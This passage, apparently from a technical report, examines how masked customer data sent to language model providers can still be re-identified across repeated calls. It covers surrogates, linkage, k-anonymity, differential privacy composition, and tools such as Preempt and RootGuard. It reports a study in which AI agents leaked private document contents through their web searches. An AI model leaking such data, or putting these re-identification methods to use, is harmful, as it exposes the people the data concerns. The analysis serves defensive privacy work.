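A placeholder such as [PERSON_1] shows an attacker that the missing words are a person's name, while a plain blank doesn't. Charpentier and Lison used only plain blanks, and some of their results suggest that labels would have helped the attacker. Without background documents, one model filled in a Polish applicant's name as "Polish" and a date as "Poland". Another gave the applicant and the government's representative the same name, a mistake that numbered placeholders would have made less likely. But the surrounding words often reveal the type anyway, as in "the German city of", and none of these studies compared labels with blanks directly.

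Jathanna compared labelled placeholders with surrogates. Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, tried to recover 196 personal details from each version of 100 messages. It recovered three from the placeholders (two of 17 places and one of 53 people's names) and none from the surrogates. This is weak evidence that surrogates are safer, because if the two were equally safe, all three recoveries would still come from the placeholders about one time in eight. Maier and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with court judgments, where a model chose the right name more often when it saw placeholders.

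Jathanna argues that no model, however capable, could recover the original from a surrogate, because the software picks the surrogate at random. This is true of the surrogate alone, but the surrounding sentence still contains clues. If the software replaces "Thornmere Rowing Club" with "Ashford Rowing Club" in a sentence about the club building a boathouse, an attacker who knows the name is false can ignore it and search for a club that is building one.

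Surrogates chosen by a fixed rule are even weaker. Duong and colleagues took medical case descriptions and swapped every word that revealed a patient's sex, such as "he" for "she" or "wife" for "husband". By a common measure, this looked more private than blanking the words out, because it misled the attacking model about most patients. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 25 to 77 per cent.

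An organisation can also use such guessing to choose stand-ins. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) describes software that replaces a detail with a broader term, then asks a language model to guess the original from the whole edited document. In one example, the model could not guess that "Monotheist" had replaced "Catholic", so the software accepted the change. A bank could test "an officer of a sports club" in the same way. If the model guesses "treasurer" because the officer was moving money, the phrase needs to be vaguer.

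## What builds up when many masked messages concern one person?

A reader who can't infer the role "treasurer" from one masked document may be able to infer it from several. An investigation produces many messages, and the model provider may keep them all. Suppose the investigator asks the model for help five times in two weeks, each time in a new conversation, and the software uses [PERSON_1] for Elena Marsh and nobody else.

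The table shows roughly how many people in the UK would fit. The counts are invented and assume that 50 towns have about 8,000 residents, and that four of those towns each have one rowing club with 60 members.

| Call | What the masked message reveals | People who fit this message | People who fit all messages so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [PERSON_1] made five transfers totalling 48,250 pounds in March 2026 | 69 million | 69 million |
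| 2 | [PERSON_1] lives in a town of 8,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | [PERSON_1] belongs to the only rowing club in town | 18,000 | 240 |
| 4 | [PERSON_1] is the club's treasurer | 200,000 | 4 |
| 5 | [PERSON_1] says she had permission | 35 million | 1 |

Masking software would let all five messages through, because the only name in them is already a placeholder. Even the most revealing message, on its own, fits 18,000 people. The last one adds only the word "she", but that identifies her if the other three treasurers are men.

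The payments make identifying [PERSON_1] more harmful, although they don't help a stranger do it. Anyone who identifies her from the later messages also learns from the first how much money she moved. More text also helped attackers in the experiments by Lermen and colleagues, but here the five messages are short, and the placeholder links them.

### A number for every searcher

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published 20 million web searches made by 657,000 Americans over three months. AOL intended the data for researchers and had replaced each username with a number that stayed the same across all of that user's searches.

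*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how two reporters found one of these users. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in one housing development, and for several people with the surname Arnold. The searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers. Any Lilburn resident might look for a landscaper, but the user number showed that one person had made all these searches.

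The number also linked Arnold to everything else she had typed, including "hand tremors" and "bipolar". She said she often looked up illnesses for worried friends, so a stranger reading the list would have drawn the wrong conclusions about her health. An investigator who asks a model about false invoices just to rule them out could leave a similarly misleading record under [PERSON_1].

AOL normally kept a record of each user's searches for one month. The three months of data came from a separate system for its own researchers, which did not record usernames. The data without usernames therefore gave the reporters more searches to combine than the normal records would have. *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up* (Jesdanun, 2006) reports that the company's chief technology officer left and that AOL fired two other workers.

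Masking software would have caught some of what AOL missed, such as the Social Security numbers that some people had typed, but it would not have prevented re-identification. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which users had searched for their own names from the same data, then had an AI agent identify people from the rest. In one successful case, the agent combined searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and local venues, none of which was enough on its own to identify the person.

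Ko and colleagues also measured how quickly small details add up. They took the film ratings of 1,000 Netflix customers, without names, and gave an agent a few ratings from one of them. The dates could be wrong by up to three weeks, and about half the ratings were off by a star. GPT-5 picked out the right customer 79 per cent of the time with two ratings, 95 per cent with four and 99 per cent with eight. An older matching program, which experts had designed for this task, was right only 56 to 60 per cent of the time with two ratings but did about as well as GPT-5 with six or more.

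A dated film rating is much like a dated bank transfer. Someone, such as the club's chair, who roughly remembered a few of Elena Marsh's payments might be able to find her in a stolen set of masked case files. But the search would be harder if the bank had far more than 1,000 files.

### Reused and fresh stand-ins

*Re-Identification of “Anonymized” Data* warns that a stand-in stops protecting someone if an organisation reuses it throughout a dataset or across several. AOL's numbers failed this way, and a single mapping table for a whole bank would have the same weakness.

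The opposite extreme is to use a new stand-in at every mention. *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019), a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, rates this as the safest policy but notes that it prevents any comparison between databases. In the Marsh note, it would also prevent the model from recognizing that the treasurer and the customer who made five transfers were the same woman.

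A bank can compromise by using the same stand-in for a person throughout a call and a new one in the next call, as the program by Elmahallawy and colleagues does for each session. The provider then can't use the labels to link the five calls in the table, and each message on its own fits thousands of people.

When placeholders start again at [PERSON_1] in each conversation, the label reveals little about which messages concern the same person. A bank might send hundreds of messages about different customers, all called [PERSON_1]. A unique number such as [PERSON_48213] would link one customer's messages, and so would a surrogate such as "Carol Finch" if the software used it for the same customer every time.

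Changing only the name does not prevent messages from being linked. Format-preserving encryption, which turns one eight-digit account number into another, gives the same result for a given account number whenever the software uses the same key. If Elena Marsh's name changes in every call but her account number always appears as 39180462, that number links the messages, so the bank has to change the key as well.

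Software that calculates stand-ins by a fixed rule also gives the same original the same stand-in each time, even if it never stores a mapping table. Worse, someone who works out the rule may be able to recover the originals. *Re-Identification of “Anonymized” Data* describes how New York's taxi regulator published trip records in 2014 with altered taxi and driver numbers. Bloggers worked out the rule for the taxi numbers and recovered the originals.

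### Joining messages by their content

Fresh stand-ins work for the five calls above because the messages have no facts in common. Real messages usually share some facts, since a model needs background to answer well. If two messages mention 48,250 pounds and a rowing club, the provider can match them even if each uses a different stand-in for the customer.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* measured how well an attacker could link conversations written by the same person. The researchers assumed the provider knew who wrote the first three quarters of the conversations in a dataset, then tried to identify who wrote the rest. Their main method converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content and looked for the closest match.

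The attack correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of developers who used coding agents, but for at most about 10 per cent of people who used a general chatbot. In both cases, it wrongly matched up to 10 per cent of the users who weren't in the earlier data. Half the chatbot conversations contained 45 words or fewer from the user. Replacing names with consistent placeholders and smoothing out the user's writing style made almost no difference.

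Developers may be easier to recognise because they return to the same project day after day, as an investigator returns to the same case. But the study linked conversations by author, so it is only indirect evidence about linking messages about the same customer. The tests on developers also covered only about 30 people whom the attacker had seen before.

Web searches can add up in the same way. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which required switching between a company's private documents and the public web. A second model saw only the web searches, in order, and tried to work out what was in the private documents.

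In one example, an agent searches twice for how much a shop's online traffic grew in 2020. It finds the answer, 15 per cent, in a private document, and then uses that figure in a web search on another subject. Anyone who can see the searches can guess that 15 per cent was the answer to the earlier question, although no single search reveals this.

A small model leaked private facts in 34.0 per cent of tasks. Telling it to be careful lowered the figure only to 25.5 per cent. Training it to do the tasks better raised the figure to 51.8 per cent, partly because the model made about twice as many searches. Also penalising leaks during training lowered it to 6.5 per cent, and the model still solved more tasks than it had at the start. It searched more often than before but named the company in fewer searches.

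These figures include facts that a single search revealed, so accumulation doesn't account for all the leaks. Gurung and colleagues also assumed that the observer saw every search in a task. A bank that split its searches between several companies might leak less to each.

### Groups that overlap

One way to protect a table of personal data is to make its details vaguer until each person looks the same as several others. Under a standard called k-anonymity, each person must have the same quasi-identifiers, such as age, sex and postcode, as at least k − 1 other people in the table. If k is 5, a reader who knows these details about someone can narrow the search to no fewer than five records.

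This protection can fail when someone combines two tables. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of two hospitals that publish patient data separately. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode and that she recently visited both hospitals.

| Published table | Patients who match Alice | Their conditions |
|---|---|---|
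| First hospital | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| Second hospital | 6 | AIDS, tuberculosis, tuberculosis, flu, cancer, cancer |

Only AIDS appears in both rows, so the employer learns why she went. Both hospitals followed the standard, but it applies to each table separately, regardless of what anyone else publishes.

Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two census datasets. From each, they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common and made each sample k-anonymous separately, with k = 5. In one dataset, combining the samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12 per cent of the shared people and narrowed it to four or fewer possibilities for over 60 per cent. In the other, the figures were about 60 per cent and about 95 per cent.

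Further releases increased the risk when k was small but added little when it was large. Larger groups therefore reduce the risk, though they also make the data less useful. The researchers assumed that the attacker could always tell which group a person was in. For one of the methods they tested, a simple rule found the right group only about 70 per cent of the time, so real attacks might succeed less often.

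Vague descriptions in a bank's messages can overlap in the same way. If the software describes Elena Marsh as "an officer of a sports club" in one message and "the treasurer of a local association" in another, a reader who links them learns that she is the treasurer of a sports club. The bank should therefore use the same vague description every time, even if it changes her placeholder. Similarly, it should not add fresh random noise to the same figure in each message.

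*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) shows that k-anonymity may give no protection even when the publisher treats every detail as a possible clue. Ganta and colleagues instead recommend differential privacy, which uses randomness to set a mathematical limit on what each release can reveal. The limit weakens with each release, but an organisation can calculate by how much.

### Keeping a running score

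Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, describes software that tracks what a user has revealed over a whole conversation. It works as follows:

1. It looks for personal details in each new message and adds them to a register for that session.
2. It calculates a risk score from the types of detail in the register, such as name, city or salary.
3. If the score is below a threshold, it sends the message as the user typed it, apart from a few items that it always blocks, such as bank account numbers.
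4. If the score reaches the threshold, it replaces the registered details with surrogates throughout the conversation, including in earlier messages, and sends the rewritten version.
5. It restores the real values in the model's answer.

The score is a sum over the types of detail found so far:

score = Σ w(v) × (1 + α × degree(v))

Here w(v) is the weight of type v, and degree(v) is the number of other types linked to it. Two types are linked once both have appeared in the session. The setting α, which Panjwani fixes at 0.3, controls how much these links raise the score.

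Take a customer who mentions a name, a city, an employer and a salary in four separate messages.

| New detail | Weight | Total weight so far | Links per type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| City | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.43 |
| Employer | 0.30 | 1.40 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Salary | 0.60 | 2.00 | 3 | 3.80 |

The final score is 2.0 × (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 3.8. With the threshold at 2.0, the software would intervene when the customer mentioned an employer. The score counts links because details are more revealing in combination, so it rises faster than it would from the weights alone.

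But the formula doesn't distinguish dangerous combinations from harmless ones. It links every type in the session to every other, so the number of links depends only on how many types have appeared. Panjwani set the weights by hand and did not check them against how often people could be identified. The score also ignores the values within each type, so living in London adds as much as living in Thornmere. If a message about Elena Marsh mentions her builder's employer, the employer raises the score as if it were hers.

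Panjwani tested CAMP on four invented conversations of 7 to 10 turns. At a threshold of 2.0, it stepped in between turn 2 and turn 5. Panjwani reports that CAMP exposed no personal details to the model, while Presidio, Microsoft's masking toolkit, exposed three to six types of detail per conversation. This comparison is hard to interpret because CAMP uses Presidio, with some added patterns, to find the details. An organisation could also replace each detail as soon as Presidio found it.

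The claim of no exposure can't apply to messages sent before the software intervened. In the general conversation, it intervened at turn 3 with a threshold of 1.5, but not until turn 5 with a threshold of 2.0. With the higher threshold, the provider must therefore have received real details scoring at least 1.5 points.

Rewriting the history can also expose the mapping between real and substitute names. The provider may already hold a message about "Elena Marsh", and now it receives the same message about "Carol Finch". Anyone who compares the two can match the names and unmask the rest of the conversation. Panjwani assumes an attacker who can read the provider's logs, so this attacker would have both versions. Masking names from the first message onward would avoid the problem.

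The five messages about Elena Marsh show another weakness. Given the original versions, CAMP would probably detect only her name, because "a town of 8,000" is not a named place and "treasurer" is not on its list. The score would stay at 0.6, and CAMP would send her real name all five times. Even if it misclassified the 48,250 pounds as a salary, the score would reach only 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56. Panjwani acknowledges that CAMP misses details that a message only implies.

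Those five messages belong to separate conversations, and the register covers only one session. CAMP would start from zero each time, but the provider could still have the earlier messages in its logs.

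## Do formal privacy guarantees hold over repeated model calls?

CAMP's risk score rises as a conversation goes on, but a score of 2.0 has no defined relationship to how much a reader could infer. Differential privacy limits how much each release can reveal and has a rule for combining those limits across releases. The combined limit may rule out very little after 16 releases.

### What epsilon limits

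Suppose the bank's software adds random noise to the 48,250 pounds in Elena Marsh's note, so that the model provider receives 41,900 or 55,300 instead. Write M for this random process, x for the true amount and x′ for any other amount. The process satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

The figure that the provider receives can be at most e^ε times as likely under one true amount as under another, so a smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection. If epsilon is 0.5, the limit is about 1.65 times, and a provider that thought two amounts equally likely before seeing the figure could be at most 62 per cent sure of one of them afterwards.

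This is too strict for sums of money. It covers any two amounts, so 48,250 pounds would have to look much like 50 pounds or 5 million, and the model could do little with the figure. Metric differential privacy loosens the limit for values that lie far apart:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two values. Close amounts stay hard to tell apart, but a provider may learn that the sum was nearer 50,000 pounds than 5 million. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case where the distance between any two different values is 1.

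A common way to meet this limit is Laplace noise. The probability density of adding an amount z is

(1 ÷ 2b) × e^(−|z| ÷ b)

so small changes are the most likely, and the chance falls away exponentially as they grow. The scale b sets how quickly. With a scale of 10,000 pounds, and distance counted in steps of 5,000 pounds, epsilon is 0.5. The table shows how many times likelier the provider's figures can be under one true amount than under the other.

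| Amount compared with 48,250 pounds | Distance in steps | Limit after one release | Limit after 16 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,250 pounds | 0.2 | 1.11 | 4.95 |
| 53,250 pounds | 1 | 1.65 | 2,981 |
| 98,250 pounds | 10 | 148 | More than 10^34 |

### Adding up sixteen releases

The last column follows from the composition rule, which says that the epsilons of several noisy releases of the same data add up. Sixteen releases with an epsilon of 0.5 each have a total epsilon of 8, and e^8 is about 2,981. A provider that initially considered two amounts 5,000 pounds apart equally likely could become 99.97 per cent sure of the right one without any breach of the guarantee.

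That is an upper limit, and a real attacker will usually learn less. The simplest attack is to average the noisy figures. Laplace noise with a scale of 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 14,142 pounds (the scale times √2). Averaging 16 independent copies divides this by √16, or 4, to give about 3,536 pounds. The chance that the attacker's estimate falls within 5,000 pounds of the truth rises from 39 to about 84 per cent. By a better measure of the evidence, which uses the exact shape of the noise, 16 releases typically favour the true amount over one 5,000 pounds away by about 5.5 to 1. This is far below the limit of 2,981 to 1, but well above the 1.1 to 1 that a single release typically gives.

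Because the simple sum is so pessimistic, mathematicians have proved tighter composition theorems. The best known, called advanced composition, accepts a small probability δ that the limit fails. In exchange, it puts the total for n releases at

ε × √(2n × ln(1 ÷ δ)) + n × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With δ at one in 100,000, the formula gives a total epsilon of about 26 for a thousand releases at 0.1 each, compared with 100 by simple addition. It helps when there are many releases and each reveals very little. For 16 releases at 0.5 each, it gives about 15, which is worse than the simple sum of 8, so a bank that sends 16 such prompts about one customer gains nothing from it. A tighter bound doesn't add noise, so an attacker can still learn just as much by averaging the releases.

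### Encryption for names, noise for numbers

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) applies metric differential privacy to prompts. Its system, Preempt, sorts sensitive details by what the model needs from them. It uses format-preserving encryption for details such as names and account numbers, on the assumption that the model needs only the right format. It adds noise to ages, salaries and balances, because the model may need the size of the number.

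The noise comes from a discrete relative of the Laplace method. For a true value x, the software picks each possible output i with a probability proportional to

e^(−ε × |x − i| ÷ 2)

The true value is the most likely single output, and closer values are always more likely than distant ones. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a request for all bank accounts with a balance above 2,000 dollars. Small changes to the balances will rarely move an account across that line, so the model can still return the right accounts. If the software had blacked out the balances, the model could not return any.

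Each user chooses a privacy budget, epsilon (ε), when registering, and Preempt applies it to each prompt separately. If a prompt contains t numbers that need noise, each gets ε ÷ t, so by the composition rule the whole prompt stays within ε. When one number depends on another, Preempt can add noise to one and calculate the other from the result, but only if someone has first told it how they are related. For a monthly salary of 1,000 dollars and an annual salary of 12,000, it adds noise to the monthly figure and multiplies the result by 12.

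Each prompt starts with a new privacy budget. Preempt deliberately keeps no record of earlier prompts, partly because storing personal data would be hard to reconcile with people's legal right to have it deleted. It therefore cannot detect that it has already released the same balance 15 times.

Because the software keeps no record, it also can't remove the noise from the bank's numbers. It can decrypt Elena Marsh's name with the key, but it leaves noised numbers as they are, so the investigator would receive a draft with the right name and the wrong sum. If the model mentions a name that wasn't in the prompt, the software may "decrypt" it into something else, unless the user supplies the original prompt for comparison.

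Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a limit on how well an attacker can tell two masked prompts apart, on a scale from 0 (guesswork) to 1 (certainty). The limit is e^(lε) plus a negligible term for the encryption, where l is the largest difference between the numbers in the two prompts. Because e^(lε) is always at least 1, the theorem as printed does not constrain the attacker. The useful guarantee is the metric one, which applies to each noised number.

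Even this guarantee depends on the code. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) examines the functions that handle money in Preempt's public release. The code first picks a range of possible outputs based on the size of the true value, then draws from that range. An output of 2 is possible if the true value is 99 but impossible if it is 100. Anyone who sees a 2 can therefore rule out 100, which no finite epsilon allows. The published design avoids this flaw by using a fixed range for each kind of number.

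### Sixteen questions about the same prices

Li and colleagues wanted to know how much a provider could learn when a small business keeps asking about the same confidential figures. Real firms don't publish their costs, so they generated 300 fictional firms, including bakeries, machine shops and clothing retailers, with typical profit margins based largely on US tax statistics. In the main test, 60 of these firms each asked a model 16 questions about pricing, suppliers and sales. Every question from a firm included the price and cost of the same product.

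The attacker in these tests represents a curious provider. It knows how the disguise works but not the secret behind it. It also knows which prompts come from the same firm, and the typical prices, costs and margins for each kind of product. It succeeds if it estimates the margin (the share of the price left after the product's cost) to within 5 percentage points, or the cost to within 10 per cent. Without looking at the firm's figures, it could succeed for 20.0 per cent of margins and 15.0 per cent of costs.

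Three of the disguises had no formal guarantee. The first multiplied all the firm's money figures by the same secret number, between 0.1 and 10. The second used a separate multiplier for each figure. The third, an order-preserving disguise, replaced each figure with another so that larger figures stayed larger. The table shows the attacker's success when the software chose a fresh secret for every prompt.

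| Disguise | Margins, 1 prompt | Margins, 16 prompts | Costs, 1 prompt | Costs, 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same multiplier for all figures | 100% | 100% | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| Separate multiplier for each figure | 17.8% | 33.9% | 18.9% | 57.2% |
| Order-preserving | 25.0% | 59.4% | 20.6% | 26.7% |

Multiplying prices and costs by the same number reveals the margin in a single prompt. For example, if a jacket sells for 104.03 dollars and costs 90.01, and the prompt shows 195.47 and 169.13, the margin is 13.5 per cent either way. The other two disguises looked safe in a single prompt, since the attacker estimated margins little better than it would have without the figures. They no longer looked safe after 16 prompts. The attacker's accuracy rose, and only the small rise for costs under the order-preserving disguise could be due to chance.

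Preempt's released noise followed the same pattern. The attacker's success on margins rose from 18.9 to 51.1 per cent at an epsilon of 2, but by only 8.3 percentage points at an epsilon of 0.5.

The order-preserving disguise is the researchers' own version of a method by Zhang and colleagues, whose code they could not find, so the result may not apply to the original. The original method would suit a bank in one way, because the outside model sees false figures and writes the code for a calculation, which the user's own computer then runs on the real figures. The investigator would get a correct total and average for the five transfers without the provider receiving either.

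### Why fresh secrets leak more

Using a new encryption key for every prompt is often safer than reusing one, but Li and colleagues found the opposite for maps that disguise numbers while preserving their order. Over 16 prompts, the same attacker's success on margins rose from 23.9 to 53.9 per cent with a fresh map for each prompt, but only from 23.9 to 24.4 per cent with one reused map.

The attacker in this comparison also used the other products in each prompt, whereas the one that reached 59.4 per cent used only the price and cost of a single product. Under a reused map, that simpler attacker would see the same two figures 16 times and learn nothing more, so reuse would look safe whether or not it was. A more exact attacker did slightly better against a reused map, rising from 24.4 to 30.0 per cent, though the uncertainty allows for a gain of up to about 14 points.

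The multipliers are the clearest example of why fresh secrets leak. Suppose the bank's software multiplies Elena Marsh's 48,250 pounds by a secret number between 0.1 and 10.

1. In the first prompt the number is 0.4, and the provider sees 19,300. The true amount must lie between 1,930 and 193,000 pounds.
2. In the second prompt the number is 8, and the provider sees 386,000. The true amount must lie between 38,600 and 3,860,000 pounds.
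3. Only amounts between 38,600 and 193,000 pounds fit both.

Every fresh multiplier can trim the range again. If the software picks multipliers evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.1 to 1 is as likely as 1 to 10, Li and colleagues show that after n prompts the range has an average width, in natural logarithms, of

2 × ln(10 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (n + 1)

After one prompt this is 4.61, so the highest possible amount is 100 times the lowest. After 16 prompts it is 0.54, so the highest is only about 1.7 times the lowest. If the software had kept 0.4 throughout, the provider would have seen 19,300 every time and stayed at step 1.

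They prove a general limit on what prompts can reveal when the secret is reused. If the true figures don't change and the choice of figures to show is fixed in advance, any number of prompts under one secret reveals no more than a single exact view of all the disguised figures. That view can still reveal a lot. With a shared multiplier, it contains every margin, so reusing the secret doesn't protect margins at all.

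Some forms of masking would not leak more over repeated calls. The order-preserving disguise leaks more with each call because each map depends on where a value lies on a fixed public scale, so every fresh map gives the provider another rough estimate of the value's position. If a map depended only on the ranking of the figures, the provider would learn only the ranking, however many fresh maps it saw. A bank might accept that for transfer amounts, but the model couldn't calculate their average from the ranking alone.

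The result for Preempt at an epsilon of 0.5 is borderline. The attacker's gain on margins was clear across all 250 firms set aside for testing, but it was indistinguishable from chance in a new sample of 60 firms, and also when the attacker's assumptions about typical prices were somewhat wrong. For bakeries the gain was close to zero at every epsilon, because the added noise overwhelmed prices of a few dollars. The other gains persisted when prices and costs changed by up to about 5 per cent between prompts. Li and colleagues did not test reusing a secret when the figures change, which a bank would need to know about because a sixth transfer would change Elena Marsh's total.

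These results all concern fictional firms, and the attacker knew which figure belonged to which product in every prompt, which a provider might have to work out. But the attacks used approximations, and better ones could recover more.

### Noising each basic value once

Li and colleagues suggest that Preempt could store one noised value per figure and reuse it, but they did not try this. Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use much the same idea in RootGuard, a system they present in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. RootGuard adds noise to each basic value, or root, once at the start. It reuses that noised value for repeated requests and calculates totals, averages and other derived values from the noised roots.

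Suppose Elena Marsh's five transfers were 9,000, 9,500, 9,800, 9,950 and 10,000 pounds, and the software changed them to 9,200, 10,100, 9,900, 10,700 and 9,700. RootGuard would give the total as 49,600 pounds and the average as 9,920, both calculated from the noised transfers. The provider could have calculated these figures itself from the same noised transfers, so it learns nothing more by asking for them.

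Software that adds noise to each answer separately would use the true total to release, say, 46,700, and then the true average to release 9,750. Multiplying that average by five gives another estimate of the total, 48,750. The provider would then have three estimates of the total (49,600, 46,700 and 48,750), and their average is 48,350, which is 100 pounds from the true figure.

RootGuard relies on a property of differential privacy called post-processing, which means that no calculation on a private output can weaken the privacy guarantee as long as it doesn't use the original data again. This is because each result of the calculation corresponds to a set of noised values that would produce it, and the guarantee already covers every such set.

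Separate noise on a derived value can be worse than one more release. Suppose the software adds noise of the same size to a monthly salary and to the annual salary. Dividing the noisy annual figure by 12 gives the monthly salary with a twelfth of the noise. In general, if a calculation f can stretch the distance between two values by a factor of up to L, then noising its result gives this guarantee for the original value:

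Pr[M(f(x)) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε × L × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(f(x′)) ∈ S]

Releasing both x and f(x) with separate noise therefore gives a total privacy loss of ε × (1 + L), and each further derived value adds its own L. For salaries, software can cancel the effect by making the noise proportional to the range of possible values. That doesn't work when a calculation stretches some differences more than others, as 1 ÷ x does for values of x from 1 to 100. Moving from 1 to 2 covers about a hundredth of the range of x but about half the range of 1 ÷ x. Close to 1, the stretching is about a hundredfold. A bank would have this problem with ratios, such as the number of months a balance would last at the customer's current rate of spending.

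Anshumaan and colleagues tested RootGuard with eight medical formulas, including a score for liver scarring, on measurements of adult men from a US health survey. An attacker asked for the noised values up to 16 times, with an epsilon of 0.1 for each release, and then estimated the true ones. The table shows the average error of those estimates as a percentage of the average true value, so a smaller percentage means less privacy.

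| Queries | Fresh noise, queries spread over all values | Fresh noise, all queries on one value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 12.3% |
| 8 | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| Any number, with RootGuard | 13.2% | 22.4% |

The attacker also knew the average and spread of each measurement in the population in the middle column but not in the right-hand column, though this made little difference. After its queries, the attacker always received one more set of values for the medical calculation itself, so it had two readings of the targeted value after one query and 17 after 16. Going from one query to 16 should therefore cut the error by a factor of √(17 ÷ 2), or 2.9, through averaging. The measured error fell from 16.5 to 5.9 per cent, a factor of 2.8.

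The paper's introduction gives a different result for fresh noise, a fall from 21.8 to 6.2 per cent between 1 and 16 queries. It states the same epsilon of 0.1 but not how the attacker spread its queries or what the attacker knew beforehand. These figures match neither attack in the detailed results and may come from an earlier version. The fall from 10.2 to 3.2 per cent is better to quote because its conditions are clear.

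RootGuard also made the medical scores more accurate. When the attacker made two queries for each root, the scores were off by 7.8 per cent with RootGuard and 20.3 per cent with fresh noise. A test in which a small OpenAI model handled the conversations gave nearly the same result. But part of this advantage comes from how the comparison allocates epsilon. With two roots, there are five turns at 0.1 each, for a total of 0.5. RootGuard uses the whole total at the start, or 0.25 per root if divided equally, so it adds less noise than a single fresh release would. This requires knowing the number of questions before answering any of them, and an investigator seldom knows that.

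RootGuard's full version gives more of the privacy budget to the values that matter most to the calculation, which makes those values easier to estimate. In the attack on one value, the attacker's error was 15.1 per cent regardless of the number of queries. This protects the value better than fresh noise does after 16 queries, but slightly worse after one.

The general theorem for RootGuard has the same weakness as Preempt's, since its limit on the attacker's advantage is never below 1. The proof contains a tighter limit of e^(ε × d) − 1 for each root. With an epsilon of 0.1, this restricts the attacker only when the two values are six steps or fewer apart on the system's thousand-step scale.

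### Names and numbers need opposite policies

A provider that sees 16 random surrogates for Elena Marsh can't recover her real name by averaging them, so using new surrogates for names doesn't create this risk. But a noised amount is useful to the model only because it is close to the true amount, so each new noised version reveals some information about the true amount.

| | Fresh version in each call | Same version in each call |
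|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for a name | Harder to link messages | Links every message about the person |
| Noised amount | The provider can average the versions | Nothing new about the amount, but the figure can link messages |

Preempt uses the less protective option in both rows. It encrypts names with one fixed key per user, so Elena Marsh gets the same false name in every prompt the investigator sends. It also draws fresh noise for her amounts each time. The provider can then use the false name to identify which amounts to average.

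It would be better to do the reverse, with the software giving Marsh a new placeholder in each call and always showing her total as 49,637 pounds. But few other customers will share that figure, so it will link her messages about as well as a name would. Rounding it to 50,000 would help and wouldn't weaken the guarantee, since rounding is post-processing, but the model would receive a less precise figure.

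Which risk matters more depends on what else the messages contain. A provider can average out fresh noise only if it can tell which amounts belong together. If every message mentions a rowing club in a town of 8,000, the provider can link them anyway, so the bank should reuse the noise. If the messages have nothing else in common, a reused figure might be the only thing that connects them.

### Outside the guarantee

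Anshumaan and colleagues follow Roy Chowdhury and colleagues in assuming that the software finds every sensitive value, but real detectors miss some. No epsilon applies to an amount that the detector misses. Even at a recall of 0.98, more than half of files with 40 personal details would contain at least one miss. If a bank advertised "an epsilon of 0.5" for such files, that guarantee would cover only the details that the software caught.

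The guarantee also doesn't cover ordinary wording. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues limit Preempt to details that are sensitive by themselves, such as an account number, and leave what the surrounding text reveals to later work. Software could encrypt Marsh's name perfectly and add noise to her transfers at a very small epsilon, but "treasurer of the only rowing club" would still go to the provider unchanged. Epsilon limits what the provider can learn about the amount but doesn't stop it from working out whose money it was. Methods that add noise to every word or character cover free text, but language models have partly reversed the noise, and adding enough to prevent this tends to ruin the text.

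The guarantee also doesn't cover copies sent out with the real figures in them. A report on suspected money laundering has to state the true sum, so the investigator, or software inside the bank, must put the real figure of 48,250 pounds back into the draft. If re-masking then skips the figure because it isn't a name or an account number, the feedback vendor receives the exact amount. If the provider also collects the feedback, the noise added to that figure in earlier prompts no longer protects it.

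Multiplying every amount in a case by the same number fails for the same reason as a secret date shift, and more completely. A provider that sees 19,300 in a prompt and 48,250 for the same item in the corrected report can work out the multiplier, 0.4, and recover every other amount in the file.

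## What do human reviewers catch, and what does review expose?

Neither encryption nor noise protects a detail that the masking software misses, so a bank may want a person to check the text before it leaves the bank. But the term "human review" covers several jobs, and each requires a different view of Elena Marsh's file.

| Job | Question | What the reviewer has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the masking | Could anything left in this text identify someone? | The masked text |
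| Checking the facts | Is the draft true? | The restored draft and the bank's records |
| Approving access | Does this colleague need the real name? | The request and the reason for it |

The investigator needs real names to check the facts because the bank's records use them. To confirm who countersigned two of the transfers, for example, the investigator has to look at the signatures and may need to ring the branch and ask about Elena Marsh and the club's chair by name.

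Someone who checks the masking only has to spot personal details the software missed. If the masked text contains "Ms Marsh told the branch", the reviewer can flag "Ms Marsh" without knowing that she is [PERSON_1]. Working from the masked text also limits what the reviewer learns. If each file has 40 personal details and the software's recall is 0.98, a reviewer who checks 1,000 files sees about 800 real details instead of 40,000. The re-masked text that Naik and colleagues' system sends to "review interfaces" would suit this job, but reviewers couldn't use it to check the facts.

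### How much one reader finds

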